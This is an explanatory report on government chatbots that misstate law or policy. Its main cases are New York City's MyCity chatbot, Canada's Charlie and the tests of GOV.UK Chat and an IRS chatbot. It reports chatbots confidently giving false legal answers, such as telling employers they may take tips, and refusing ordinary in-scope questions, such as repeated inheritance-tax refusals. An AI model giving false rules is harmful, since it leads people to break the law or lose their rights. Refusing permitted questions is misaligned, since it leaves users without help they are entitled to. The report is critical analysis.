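# Government Chatbots That Misstate Law or Policy: Cases, Liability and Safeguards

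## What is an official chatbot, and when does it misstate the law?

An official chatbot is a conversational tool that a public body, or a contractor acting for it, uses to answer questions about law, policy or entitlements. Tax agencies use them to explain deductions and deadlines, immigration agencies to explain visas and citizenship, and courts to explain forms and procedure. The National Center for State Courts' *Court Chatbots* defines a chatbot more generally, as software that imitates a question-and-answer exchange with a person. The reasons for having one are mostly practical. According to *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, chatbots stretch a limited staff, answer more consistently than a large call centre, and work at all hours.

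Tax agencies have adopted chatbots most widely. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that 70.7% of tax administrations had a working virtual assistant in 2023, up from 34.5% in 2018. The share is lower across government as a whole. Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark 2026 Insight Report* (2026), a survey of European government websites, found that 23% of the national portals it assessed in 2025 offered live support from an AI chatbot. (The figure was 26% a year earlier, but the fall comes mainly from a change in how the assessors classified services.) The Canada Revenue Agency's newest chatbot alone answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, according to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for Parliament.

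The public bodies are government agencies, courts, and cities and other local authorities. A quasi-public body does public work at arm's length from government, such as a company that runs a benefit scheme under contract or a publicly funded charity that helps people fill in court forms. It doesn't matter who built the software, so a city that buys its chatbot from a vendor is still the body answering its residents. Airlines and other private firms belong to neither group. This report covers them only because courts have ruled on what their chatbots told customers, and have decided few if any cases about public bodies' chatbots.

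### From statute to answer

A legislature passes a statute, and an agency makes regulations under powers the statute gives it. Both are legally binding. Guidance is the agency's explanation of the statute and regulations, and is not itself law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) uses the word "guidance" broadly, to cover interpretive rules, general statements of policy and anything else that agencies treat as guidance. If the guidance and the law differ, the law ordinarily decides the person's case.

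A chatbot's answer is usually one step further removed from the law, because it explains guidance that itself explains the law. Agencies know this and tend to disclaim the answers. ACUS notes that US agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance, and the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* tells people to use its assistant's information "at your own risk".

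Any of these steps can lose a condition. Take an invented winter heating grant. The statute gives the grant to people of limited means who bear the cost of heating their home. Regulations fill in the terms:

- "Limited means" is a household income under £20,000 a year.
- A tenant whose rent includes heating bears the cost only if the tenancy agreement lists heating as a separate charge.
- Claims close on 31 March.

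The agency then writes a web page in plain English, telling people that they can get the grant if their household income is under £20,000 and they pay for their own heating, and that they must claim by 31 March. It moves the rule about tenancy agreements to a second page, for landlords. Somebody who writes a two-sentence chatbot reply from the first page may keep the income limit and the date but drop the heating condition. The income limit and deadline would be correct, but a tenant who read the reply would get the law wrong. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that the law professors Leigh Osofsky and Joshua Blank noticed this kind of loss in US tax guidance, where exceptions became less prominent and standards became simpler.

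### Three designs and one question

Suppose a tenant with a household income of £18,000 asks, "My rent includes heating. Can I get the heating grant?" The correct answer is yes if the tenancy agreement lists heating separately, and no otherwise. The answer the tenant gets depends a good deal on how the chatbot works.

A scripted chatbot matches the question to an answer that staff wrote in advance. In the simplest version, keywords in the question select a standard response. The words "heating grant" and "can I get" would bring up the eligibility reply, and the tenant would read that claimants need an income under £20,000 and must pay for their own heating. The detail about the rent wouldn't affect the match. Charlie, a Canada Revenue Agency chatbot, is rule-based and draws its answers from pre-determined scripts, according to the Canadian news site CFJC Today (2025). An advantage of this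 design for legal subjects is that lawyers can read every possible answer before the public does. ACUS recommends that agencies also publish the full set of questions and replies. However, a flaw in one script reaches everyone whose question triggers it.

In a decision tree, the software asks the user questions, and each reply determines the next question until a branch ends in a result. This hardly feels like a chat, but it does the same job, and ACUS treats the two together. A large example is the Interactive Tax Assistant run by the IRS, the US tax agency. It covers dozens of topics, from whether a person must file a return to whether jury pay is taxable, and the IRS describes its answers as specific to the user's circumstances.

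The tenant can easily answer a first question about income. The second might be "Do you pay for your own heating?", and the tenant must then decide whether paying through the rent counts, which is the point of law that prompted their question. If they answer "no", the branch ends with a refusal. A third question about the tenancy agreement would give the right result, but the tree would include it only if its designers knew about the exception and thought it worth a branch. Blank and Osofsky's *Automating Federal Agencies* makes a similar criticism of the IRS tool, which asks taxpayers to answer yes or no to whether an expense is necessary for their business.

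The newest design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), combines a search engine with a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. The software searches a chosen set of documents, and the model then writes an answer from the results. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government launched in its mobile app in May 2026, works this way, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the stages in some detail.

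Before taking questions, the system filters GOV.UK pages to favour authoritative and current ones, and splits each page into sections that keep their headings. When a question arrives, one filter blocks inappropriate requests, and a router sorts the rest into greetings, requests for advice, questions that published guidance can answer, and other categories. A semantic search finds the sections closest in meaning to the question, which helps when the wording is unusual. A second ranking moves the more current and relevant kinds of document up the list. The model receives these sections with an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. It writes a reply that cites the pages, and a final filter checks the reply.

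The answer the tenant gets depends heavily on what the search returns. If it returns both the main page and the landlords' page, the model can combine them and tell the tenant to look at the tenancy agreement, an answer that nobody had to write in advance. If it returns only the main page, the model will probably reply that the tenant cannot claim, because the heating comes with the rent. That reply would match its source but could still be wrong. The model may also hallucinate, which the official help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains as confidently providing false information. For example, it might invent a half-rate grant for tenants. Scripts and trees cannot hallucinate, though the people who write them can make mistakes.

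The tenant may also be asking for advice rather than information. GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), but the two are hard to separate. "Who can get the grant?" is a request for information, while "Can I get it?" is close to a request for advice, and people mostly ask the second.

An agency can also change its chatbot's design without users noticing much. In October 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered from scripts while the agency piloted a generative version. That autumn the agency was expanding the generative tool's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, and its chat page now describes the virtual assistant as a generative tool that uses Canada.ca content. A test result for "the tax agency's chatbot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which design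 was tested and when.

### Four kinds of misstatement

A misstatement is an answer that would give a reasonable reader a wrong view of their rights or duties, through a false claim or an omission. Each answer is compared with the law in force on the day it is given, as that law applies to the person who asked. The examples below all concern the invented heating grant.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
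|---|---|---|
| False rule | The answer contains a rule that the law does not | "You can claim if your household income is under £30,000." |
| Material omission | The answer leaves out a condition, threshold or exception that could change the result for this person | "You can claim if your household income is under £20,000," to a tenant whose rent includes heating |
| Right rule, wrong facts | The rule is correct, but the answer misreads or assumes something about the person | "Household income must be under £20,000. You earn £18,000, so you qualify," to someone whose partner also earns £15,000 |
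| Out-of-date rule | The answer gives a rule that has since changed | "You have until 31 March," after an amendment moved the deadline to 28 February |

The categories overlap a little. An out-of-date rule is also a false rule, but it was once true, and the error comes from a failure to update the tool. UNC School of Law reports that changes in the law do not always reach the technical teams that maintain US federal tools. Hallucination is a cause of error rather than a fifth kind, since it often produces false rules but careless human authors can produce them too.

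Omissions are probably the hardest to spot, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Whether an omission is material depends on who is asking. A homeowner who pays the gas bill loses nothing when a reply leaves out the rule on tenancy agreements, but a tenant may lose the grant. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested the tax agency's human phone agents in 2025, placing 167 calls with general tax and benefit questions and rating the responses separately for accuracy and completeness. On benefits, 56% of responses were accurate and 33% were complete. On business taxes, 54% were accurate and 31% were complete, and on individual taxes both figures were 17%. The audit did not test chatbots, but its results suggest that a test of accuracy alone can miss a large part of the problem.

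Answers that apply the right rule to the wrong facts are dangerous because they seem tailored to the user. People who type in their circumstances may assume that the tool has taken every detail into account, "which may or may not be the case", as ACUS puts it. A printed leaflet carries less of this risk because readers don't expect it to account for personal details such as their partner's salary.

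Blank and Osofsky found examples of the IRS tool wrongly allowing deductions and of it wrongly denying them. A taxpayer who claims a deduction that the law denies can end up owing the tax and a penalty. One who forgoes a valid deduction has no dispute with the agency and may never learn that the answer was wrong.

A chatbot does not misstate the law when it declines a question or gives a partial answer and says it is incomplete, though it may waste the user's time. When courts disagree about a rule, however, an answer that presents one reading as settled is misleading even if that reading later prevails, and is best treated as a material omission. ACUS asks agencies to be open about the limits of their answers when the law is unclear or depends heavily on the facts.

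An answer can also agree with official guidance and still misstate the law. The Government Digital Service checks GOV.UK Chat for groundedness, meaning that a response sticks to the content the search retrieved, and for factual accuracy, which it defines by reference to GOV.UK sources. Both are sensible engineering measures, but suppose the agency behind the heating grant had never published the rule about tenancy agreements. A reply telling the tenant they were ineligible could then pass both checks and still misstate the law for a tenant whose agreement lists heating separately.

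## What went wrong with New York City's business chatbot?

New York City's MyCity chatbot answered business owners' questions about city rules from autumn 2023 until early 2026. Within six months of launch, journalists found that employers and landlords who followed some of its answers would break the law. The city kept it online for almost two more years, arguing that a new tool needs public use to improve.

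### A promise of accurate answers

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a programme to put the city's services on one website, though the city comptroller dates the launch to September. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, which suggests some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

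In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Adams presented the limited set of sources as the main safeguard. He said the open internet is full of misinformation, but the city's chatbot would give people "the accurate and correct information". He also said the city would connect people to a human if the chatbot couldn't help. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, promised owners that they would never again have to search page after page.

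Kim was still confident the following March. At a panel discussion, he mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

### What the journalists asked

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published its first findings on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024, republished 2026) describes how reporters typed short questions that a business owner or landlord might ask, such as "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?" They got similar errors in other languages. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid charity, then tested the chatbot herself and found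 more false answers about housing.

The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. When one reporter asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants pay their rent, it correctly said yes. Ten colleagues then asked the same question, and it told all of them no. A few days later, a lawyer for tenants asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and the chatbot flatly said no. The Markup asked that question twice more in the same words and got two answers that were very different from the one the lawyer received.

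The first report describes wrong answers on five subjects from the reporters' own tests and on two from Black's. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The tests still show that false answers were easy to get on ordinary subjects.

Other journalists soon tried the chatbot. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses*, reported tests by the Associated Press on 3 April. StateScoop, which covers state and local government technology, asked the chatbot questions the same day for *After giving wrong answers, NYC chatbot to stay online for testing*. Entrepreneur magazine followed on 5 April with Shibu (2024), *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*. The table compares the main wrong answers with the law in force in spring 2024.

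| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | Employers may take a cut of workers' tips | Employers may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | The Markup, StateScoop |
| Cashless shops | Shops and restaurants may refuse cash | Since 19 November 2020 they must accept it | The Markup, Shibu |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with them | Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live | The Markup |
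| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Black, for The Markup |
| Rent levels | There are no restrictions on residential rent | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes | Black, for The Markup |
| Work schedules | No rules govern notice of schedule changes | Such rules exist | The Markup |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home may conceal its prices | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this | The Markup |
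| Minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 an hour | Shibu |
| Card surcharges | A business need not post the full price, surcharge included, before checkout | Since February 2024 it must | Shibu |
| Harassment complaints | An employer may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment | State human rights law forbids this | Offenhartz |

Most of these answers state false rules, and nearly all of those rules permit something the law forbids. An owner who relied on them would risk a penalty, but a worker, tenant or customer would suffer the immediate loss. The answer on card surcharges looks more like an out-of-date rule, since the law had changed only two months earlier.

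The chatbot also erred in the other direction, telling StateScoop that a business could not refuse to serve violent customers and citing the city's bill of rights for business owners. It told the Associated Press that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it informed the customers.

### The city's response

Adams defended the chatbot at a press conference on 2 April 2024. He said it was "wrong in some areas" and the city would fix it, but "you can't stay in the lab forever". According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024), Deputy Mayor Maria Torres-Springer said that the city had always called the chatbot a pilot, that updates were already planned, and that a notice on the site warned people not to rely on it for legal advice. Another deputy mayor, named in the transcript only as Levy, objected that many of the journalists' questions had nothing to do with small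 business.

Levy's objection is weak. As a reporter in the room pointed out, many small businesses own a building and rent out the apartments upstairs, and Adams himself agreed that the question about notice of schedule changes was relevant to small businesses. The chatbot had also answered the supposedly irrelevant questions instead of declining them.

Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, complained that the journalists should have brought the errors to the city first. But The Markup had contacted the city's technology office and printed its emailed reply. The office said the chatbot had already given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers, but supplied no figures to support that.

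The warning that Torres-Springer mentioned was partly new. Before the investigation, a small note on the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The same page described the tool as trained to provide official business information and suggested checking answers against the links provided, although many answers had none. After the investigation, the city labelled the chatbot "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot on 2 April whether it could be used for professional business advice, it still answered yes.

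The city also seems to have made the chatbot more cautious. According to an interview that Nieman Lab republished from The Markup later that year, the chatbot would answer fewer questions than before. But in March 2025, the city added material from 311, its general information line, so the chatbot was supposed to cover far more subjects.

### The comptroller's audit

The city's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, examined the chatbot in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025. The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer and found that it had failed to answer 23. It refused questions about subjects including rubbish collection and business licences, replying that it could discuss only New York City government.

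The auditors then ran their own tests. The chatbot refused to answer when they asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. Small changes in wording also affected its replies. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, while "5 year old kid" got a full one. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

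The office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and produced almost no hallucinations. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the wrong total, and that using the number of questions people asked would have given figures between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's figure also left out answers that its own staff had marked as having "room for improvement".

User ratings don't settle how well the chatbot worked. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative, but people may be more inclined to rate an answer that annoyed them. The office preferred to express negative ratings as a share of all responses, about 2.25%, which treats everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. Both figures may also miss confident false answers, since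 users who get them have no particular reason to complain.

In the audit's examples, the chatbot refuses to answer or gives inconsistent replies, rather than making false statements of the rules, as it did in 2024. It may therefore have become less dangerous, though partly by answering fewer questions.

### Closure and cost

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, announced that month that he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had replaced it with a notice, quoted in Futurism's *Fight City Hall*, that the "beta test has ended".

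Mamdani's figure is close to the $600,000 that the city had earlier been reported to have spent building the chatbot's foundations, according to an ABC report cited by Shibu. Neither figure is a full account of the cost. Officials could not give journalists a cost at the launch, and The Markup found that the cost of maintenance was still unclear at the end. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the City Council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not on the public record. If most of the half-million had gone on construction, closing the chatbot would have recovered little of it. Mamdani acknowledged that the sum could not close a $12 billion budget gap.

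The much larger figures in press coverage are for all of MyCity, which includes a childcare portal and other services. At a council hearing in September 2024, officials put spending on MyCity at about $60 million over 67 contracts, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Contract details and spending for MyCity development* (2024). The New York City Council's *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024), issued the same day, lists 97 contracts. By October 2025 the total had passed $100 million, the NYC Comptroller found, and the technology office wanted about $81 million more. Based on the reported figures, building the chatbot made up well under 1% of MyCity spending.

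### Did the chatbot have to learn in public?

Adams's argument has some merit, because no amount of private testing would have produced a perfect chatbot. Staff can't predict every way people will phrase a question, and real users are good at exposing faults like the trouble with "kid 5 year old". Jonathan Soma, a professor of data journalism at Columbia University, told The Markup in the interview on Nieman Lab that getting such a chatbot to be right every time is almost impossible.

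But most of the errors that made the news involved simple or established rules. The minimum wage is a single number, the cash rule was more than three years old, and, as Quartz noted, discrimination against tenants by source of income had been illegal since 2008. A city lawyer with a list of common questions could have found these errors in an afternoon. Soma built a small chatbot of similar design for a teaching video, and it correctly answered some of the questions about landlords that the city's chatbot had got wrong. He thought the failures were so basic that the city's documents might never have been loaded properly. That is a guess, and outsiders could do little to check it because Microsoft had told the city that the training data was proprietary, according to *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (Brennan, 2024).

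The city did some testing before or around the launch. It gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but they found it had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

A public pilot also depends on users noticing mistakes, and people who ask what the law is usually don't know the answer. The journalists spotted the errors because they had checked the law. City staff could have checked the chatbot's answers the same way without releasing it to the public.

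The city also has to act on what a pilot reveals. Adams said that he had passed the story to his team, and some of the answers had improved by 5 April. But the chatbot was still wrong about tips on 3 April and about cashless shops on 5 April, a week after publication. Adams had conceded that the results of a pilot might justify taking the tool down, but the city doesn't appear to have set a standard for deciding when to do so. In 2025 officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

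Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024) describes the chatbot as a pilot from the start, and Adams compared it to the first iPhone. But he also promised accurate answers, so the launch did not sound much like an experiment. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people tend to trust what they read on a government website.

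The city had options between keeping the chatbot in a laboratory and putting it on its main website for businesses. It could have invited a few hundred owners to try the chatbot while staff checked the answers, or blocked questions about wages and housing until it had corrected the answers. Los Angeles had been more cautious, using chatbots with closely curated content and no large language model. Adams's argument supports a supervised trial with business owners, but it does not justify leaving answers online that the city knew were false.

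### Did anyone get into trouble?

No business is publicly known to have been fined or sued because it followed one of the chatbot's answers, and neither The Markup's reporting nor the comptroller's audit identifies one. The closest report came from Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade association for the city's restaurants and bars. He told The Markup that an owner had alerted him to inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers, but that owner had evidently recognized the errors.

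This is fairly weak evidence that the answers did no harm. An owner facing a penalty might not mention the chatbot, whether or not its answer would have been a defence. According to the chatbot's page, the city would review questions to improve the answers but otherwise delete data within 30 days, so a later investigator might find no record of the exchange.

The chatbot's wrong answers often posed the greatest risk to people who hadn't asked the questions. If a landlord turned away a family with a housing voucher because of the chatbot, the family would have had no way of knowing why. Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union gave StateScoop a similar example of a tenant who gets a wrong answer about repairs and never exercises their rights.

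## What have tests of tax and court chatbots found?

Auditors, a charity and a consumer organisation have tested tax chatbots in the past two years. They found false answers, answers that left out important conditions, and many questions the chatbots couldn't answer. The tests differ greatly in size. The most widely reported result, that Canada's tax chatbot answered two out of six questions correctly, comes from one of the smallest.

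### Six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency launched Charlie, its scripted chatbot, in February 2020. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie as a small part of its October 2025 audit of the agency's phone lines. The auditors asked six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and Charlie answered two accurately. Other AI tools publicly available online answered five accurately. The auditors also found that Charlie's replies were brief and lacked context.

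Liberal MP Anthony Housefather asked Auditor General Karen Hogan how Charlie, the government's specialised tool, could do worse than an ordinary public one. Hogan replied that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax, so it had difficulty with questions about business taxes (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*).

At least two of the six questions therefore fell outside Charlie's content. If it missed both, it answered two of the other four correctly. The benefits questions may also have been outside its content, although the audit describes Charlie as a tool for questions about taxes and benefits.

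Hogan's explanation doesn't excuse the result, because a small-business owner who uses the tax agency's chatbot has no way of knowing that its scripts cover only personal tax. But it does affect how to interpret the score, since a chatbot that declines a business question hasn't misstated anything. The auditors counted only accurate answers, so the four failures could be false statements, useless replies or a mixture.

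Six questions are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. If Charlie answered a fixed share of taxpayers' questions correctly and the auditors picked their six at random, its score of two gives an exact 95% confidence interval for that share of about 4% to 78%. For the other tools, with five right, the interval is about 36% to almost 100%.

A question-by-question comparison is hardly more conclusive. To finish three ahead, the other tools must have beaten Charlie on three questions and lost on none, or beaten it on four and lost on one. The first case is more favourable to them, but even if all the tools were equally good, the others would win all three questions one time in eight, the same chance as a coin landing heads three times in a row.

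Even these calculations overstate what the test can show, because the auditors chose the questions and gave each subject equal weight regardless of what people ask. The result was a good reason to examine Charlie properly, but it did not measure how often Charlie was wrong.

In *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, Nardi (2025) reported in the National Post that the chatbot had given auditors wrong answers 66% of the time, and the headline called it wrong most of the time. The article is more useful on cost. The agency told Parliament that it had spent over C$18 million on Charlie since the 2018–19 fiscal year, including C$13.67 million on salaries and C$3.21 million on IT consultants. People had asked Charlie over 18 million questions, so each one cost about a dollar. That may be cheap compared with a phone call, but only if the answer makes the call unnecessary.

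The agency's documents also mention a period when Charlie's "accuracy threshold" was 70%. Nardi took this to mean that 30% of its answers to the agency's testers were inaccurate. The threshold could also have been a minimum the agency had set, in which case the figure is little evidence of how Charlie performed.

### Were the phone agents any better?

When Hogan presented the audit, she said that Charlie, at 33%, was "a little more accurate" than an agent answering a question about personal taxes, according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) turned this into a general claim that taxpayers were more likely to get an accurate response from the chatbot than from an agent.

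The audit's figures contradict the general claim. The agents scored below Charlie only on individual taxes, at 17%. They were right more than half the time on benefits and business taxes. Hogan's narrower version matches the figures, but six questions are too few to distinguish a chatbot that is right 33% of the time from one that is right 17% of the time.

The figures for the agents are more reliable, because the auditors made 167 calls. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for the agency, still questioned them in February 2026. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026), he said he had been told that the result came from 50 of the 32 million calls the agency receives in a year. He was probably referring to the calls about individual taxes, since the auditors made 150 calls to the general lines on three subjects, an average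 of 50 each.

The precision of a random sample depends on how many calls are in it and hardly at all on how many the agency receives, so the 32 million figure is irrelevant. If 50 calls produced one answer each and 17% of the answers were right, the 95% interval would run from roughly 8% to 30%. That estimate is imprecise, but even 30% accuracy would be bad.

A better objection is that the choice of questions may have affected the results. The auditors also listened to a representative sample of the agency's own recordings, in which the agents answered much more accurately. The table shows the share of accurate answers in each test.

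| Subject | Auditors' test calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The auditors asked only tax questions, while real callers also asked general questions that could be easier, such as how to contact another part of the agency. The same workforce could therefore score 17% or 50% on individual taxes, depending on who chose the questions. A chatbot's score also depends on the choice of questions.

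The agency's phone agents were mostly accurate on questions about a caller's own account, which make up about 80% of the calls they answer. Charlie couldn't look at anyone's account and handled only general questions, on which the agents were mostly less accurate. A taxpayer who gave up on the chatbot and rang the agency therefore couldn't be sure of getting a better answer.

The agency also did little to catch its agents' mistakes. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. In one recorded call, the agency's reviewer assessed a single answer and marked the call as accurate, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also found that when a reviewer identified misinformation, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

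### The generative version

Nardi reported that the agency upgraded Charlie to a generative chatbot in November 2025, although the pilot version had been answering the public's questions since at least April. The agency said that tests before the release had shown an accuracy of about 90%, but that it could not determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample would give a good estimate with far less work. If experts checked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

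The new version received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). The agency presents this as a success for self-service, but the number doesn't measure accuracy. If the 90% accuracy figure held up in public use, about 66,000 of the answers were inaccurate.

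*Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, the only available account, is a second-hand summary of an outside test by tax expert Joseph Devaney. He held nine conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong response. The chatbot also handled vague prompts poorly, for example about the reporting rules for bare trusts, in which one person holds property in name only for another. One error in nine is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to 48%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the agency's figure.

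The Canadian government has run much larger trials of a separate service, AI Answers, which covers several departments including the tax agency. Canada.ca (2025) gives these results:

| Trial | Questions | Web pages offering the service | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 2 | 94% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 12 | 95% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 112 | 96.7% |

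Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions, or roughly 2,350, which is enough that chance is no longer the main concern. The remaining doubts are about what the experts counted as accurate, particularly when an answer left something out, and about a government evaluating its own service. Accuracy did not fall as the service expanded from two web pages to 112, which is encouraging because a wider range of questions could easily have exposed new weaknesses.

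### Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat

Two British organisations tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions after it launched in May 2026. The first, a tax charity called the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), asked it a series of common questions that month. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail, and they range from good to wrong.

The good answer was to someone with £5,000 in bank interest who asked whether to file a tax return. The chatbot said that people must register if their savings income is over £10,000, and that £5,000 is below this threshold. It also warned that other circumstances can make a return necessary, and briefly explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one, which the person would probably have asked next.

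The wrong answer was about capital gains tax, which people pay on the increase in value of things they sell or give away. LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe the tax, and the chatbot said they would not. The law generally treats such a gift as if it were a sale at market value. If a woman bought a rental flat for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she has made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, even though she has received no money.

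This rule is false, and relying on it is costly. The giver has no sale proceeds to pay the tax with, and may not learn of it until long after the sister owns the property.

In the third question, an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether they would have to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with their heating bills. People with a total taxable income over £35,000 have to pay it back. The chatbot began its reply with a clear no, which is correct if the pension is the person's only income. Another £2,500 in wages from a part-time job would take the total over the threshold and change the answer to yes.

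The reply also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. That concern is reasonable because the first line answers exactly what the pensioner asked, without suggesting that other income matters. The reply could have opened with "No, if that is your only income."

LITRG thought GOV.UK Chat was less accurate on tax than the 90% the government had reported for all topics, but acknowledged that its own samples were much smaller. It did not say how many questions it asked or how many answers were wrong, so its view is an informed impression rather than an estimate of accuracy.

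The consumer organisation Which? ran the other test. Its writer Ruby Flanagan asked the chatbot questions that readers often raise, including one about tax on rental income. It got the basics right, explaining that landlords pay income tax on rent and that the first £1,000 is tax-free. It also gave the income limits for reporting and the October deadline for new landlords to register.

Flanagan noticed that the chatbot left out three points. It did not mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Nor did it explain the special treatment of mortgage interest, which landlords cannot simply deduct as an expense. It also did not warn about Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that became compulsory in April 2026 for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000.

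The first omission could lead a landlord to pay too little tax. A landlord who collects £12,000 in rent and has £4,000 in expenses should choose to deduct the expenses, leaving £8,000 to be taxed. A landlord who has read only that the first £1,000 is tax-free might deduct that as well and declare £7,000. At the basic income tax rate of 20%, they would underpay by £200.

A short answer to a broad question has to leave things out, and how serious the other two omissions are depends on the landlord. Making Tax Digital does not yet affect someone who rents out one small flat, and mortgage interest is irrelevant to someone without a mortgage.

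When Flanagan asked directly about Making Tax Digital, however, the chatbot gave her a detailed answer with the thresholds and starting dates. A landlord who doesn't know to ask about the system may read the answer on rental income and remain unaware that it exists.

Flanagan also asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot refused three times, the third time telling her to rephrase the question. She did, and it refused again. These responses did not misstate the law, but the suggestion to rephrase was unhelpful if the chatbot would never discuss the subject.

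Which? raised one much weaker complaint. Asked whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot said no, because tax starts with the next penny. Which? considered this technically right but potentially misleading, though the answer seems unlikely to cost anyone money.

### The IRS chatbot that nobody had checked

Testers in Britain mostly found that chatbots gave confident answers with something wrong or missing. An American audit of a chatbot with an older, scripted design found far more questions left unanswered. That chatbot is run by the part of the IRS that deals with unpaid tax and missing returns, and has been answering questions since December 2021. It is separate from the Interactive Tax Assistant that Blank and Osofsky studied.

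The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that auditors tested an IRS chatbot in March 2025. They followed 206 paths through its menus, each from the opening prompt to the closing survey, and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and another offered a form to download without instructions for filling it in.

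The search box did far worse. The auditors typed in 53 terms, and the chatbot failed to recognise or gave an insufficient reply to 44 of them. "Debit Card" returned the opening menu, and some other terms returned lines of programming code. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could choose only from the menus.

None of the auditors' published examples is a false statement of tax law. Someone who gets a page of code knows at once that the chatbot has failed and can try another route, but the person giving a house to a sister can't tell that it has. Obviously unhelpful answers still do harm when a tax debt is growing or a deadline is close.

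Users could move from the chatbot to a live chat with an IRS employee, but the auditors classed 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, including those where the user gave up before reaching anyone. The exact share is uncertain because the IRS's data was poor. For example, one report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, when the system allowed three.

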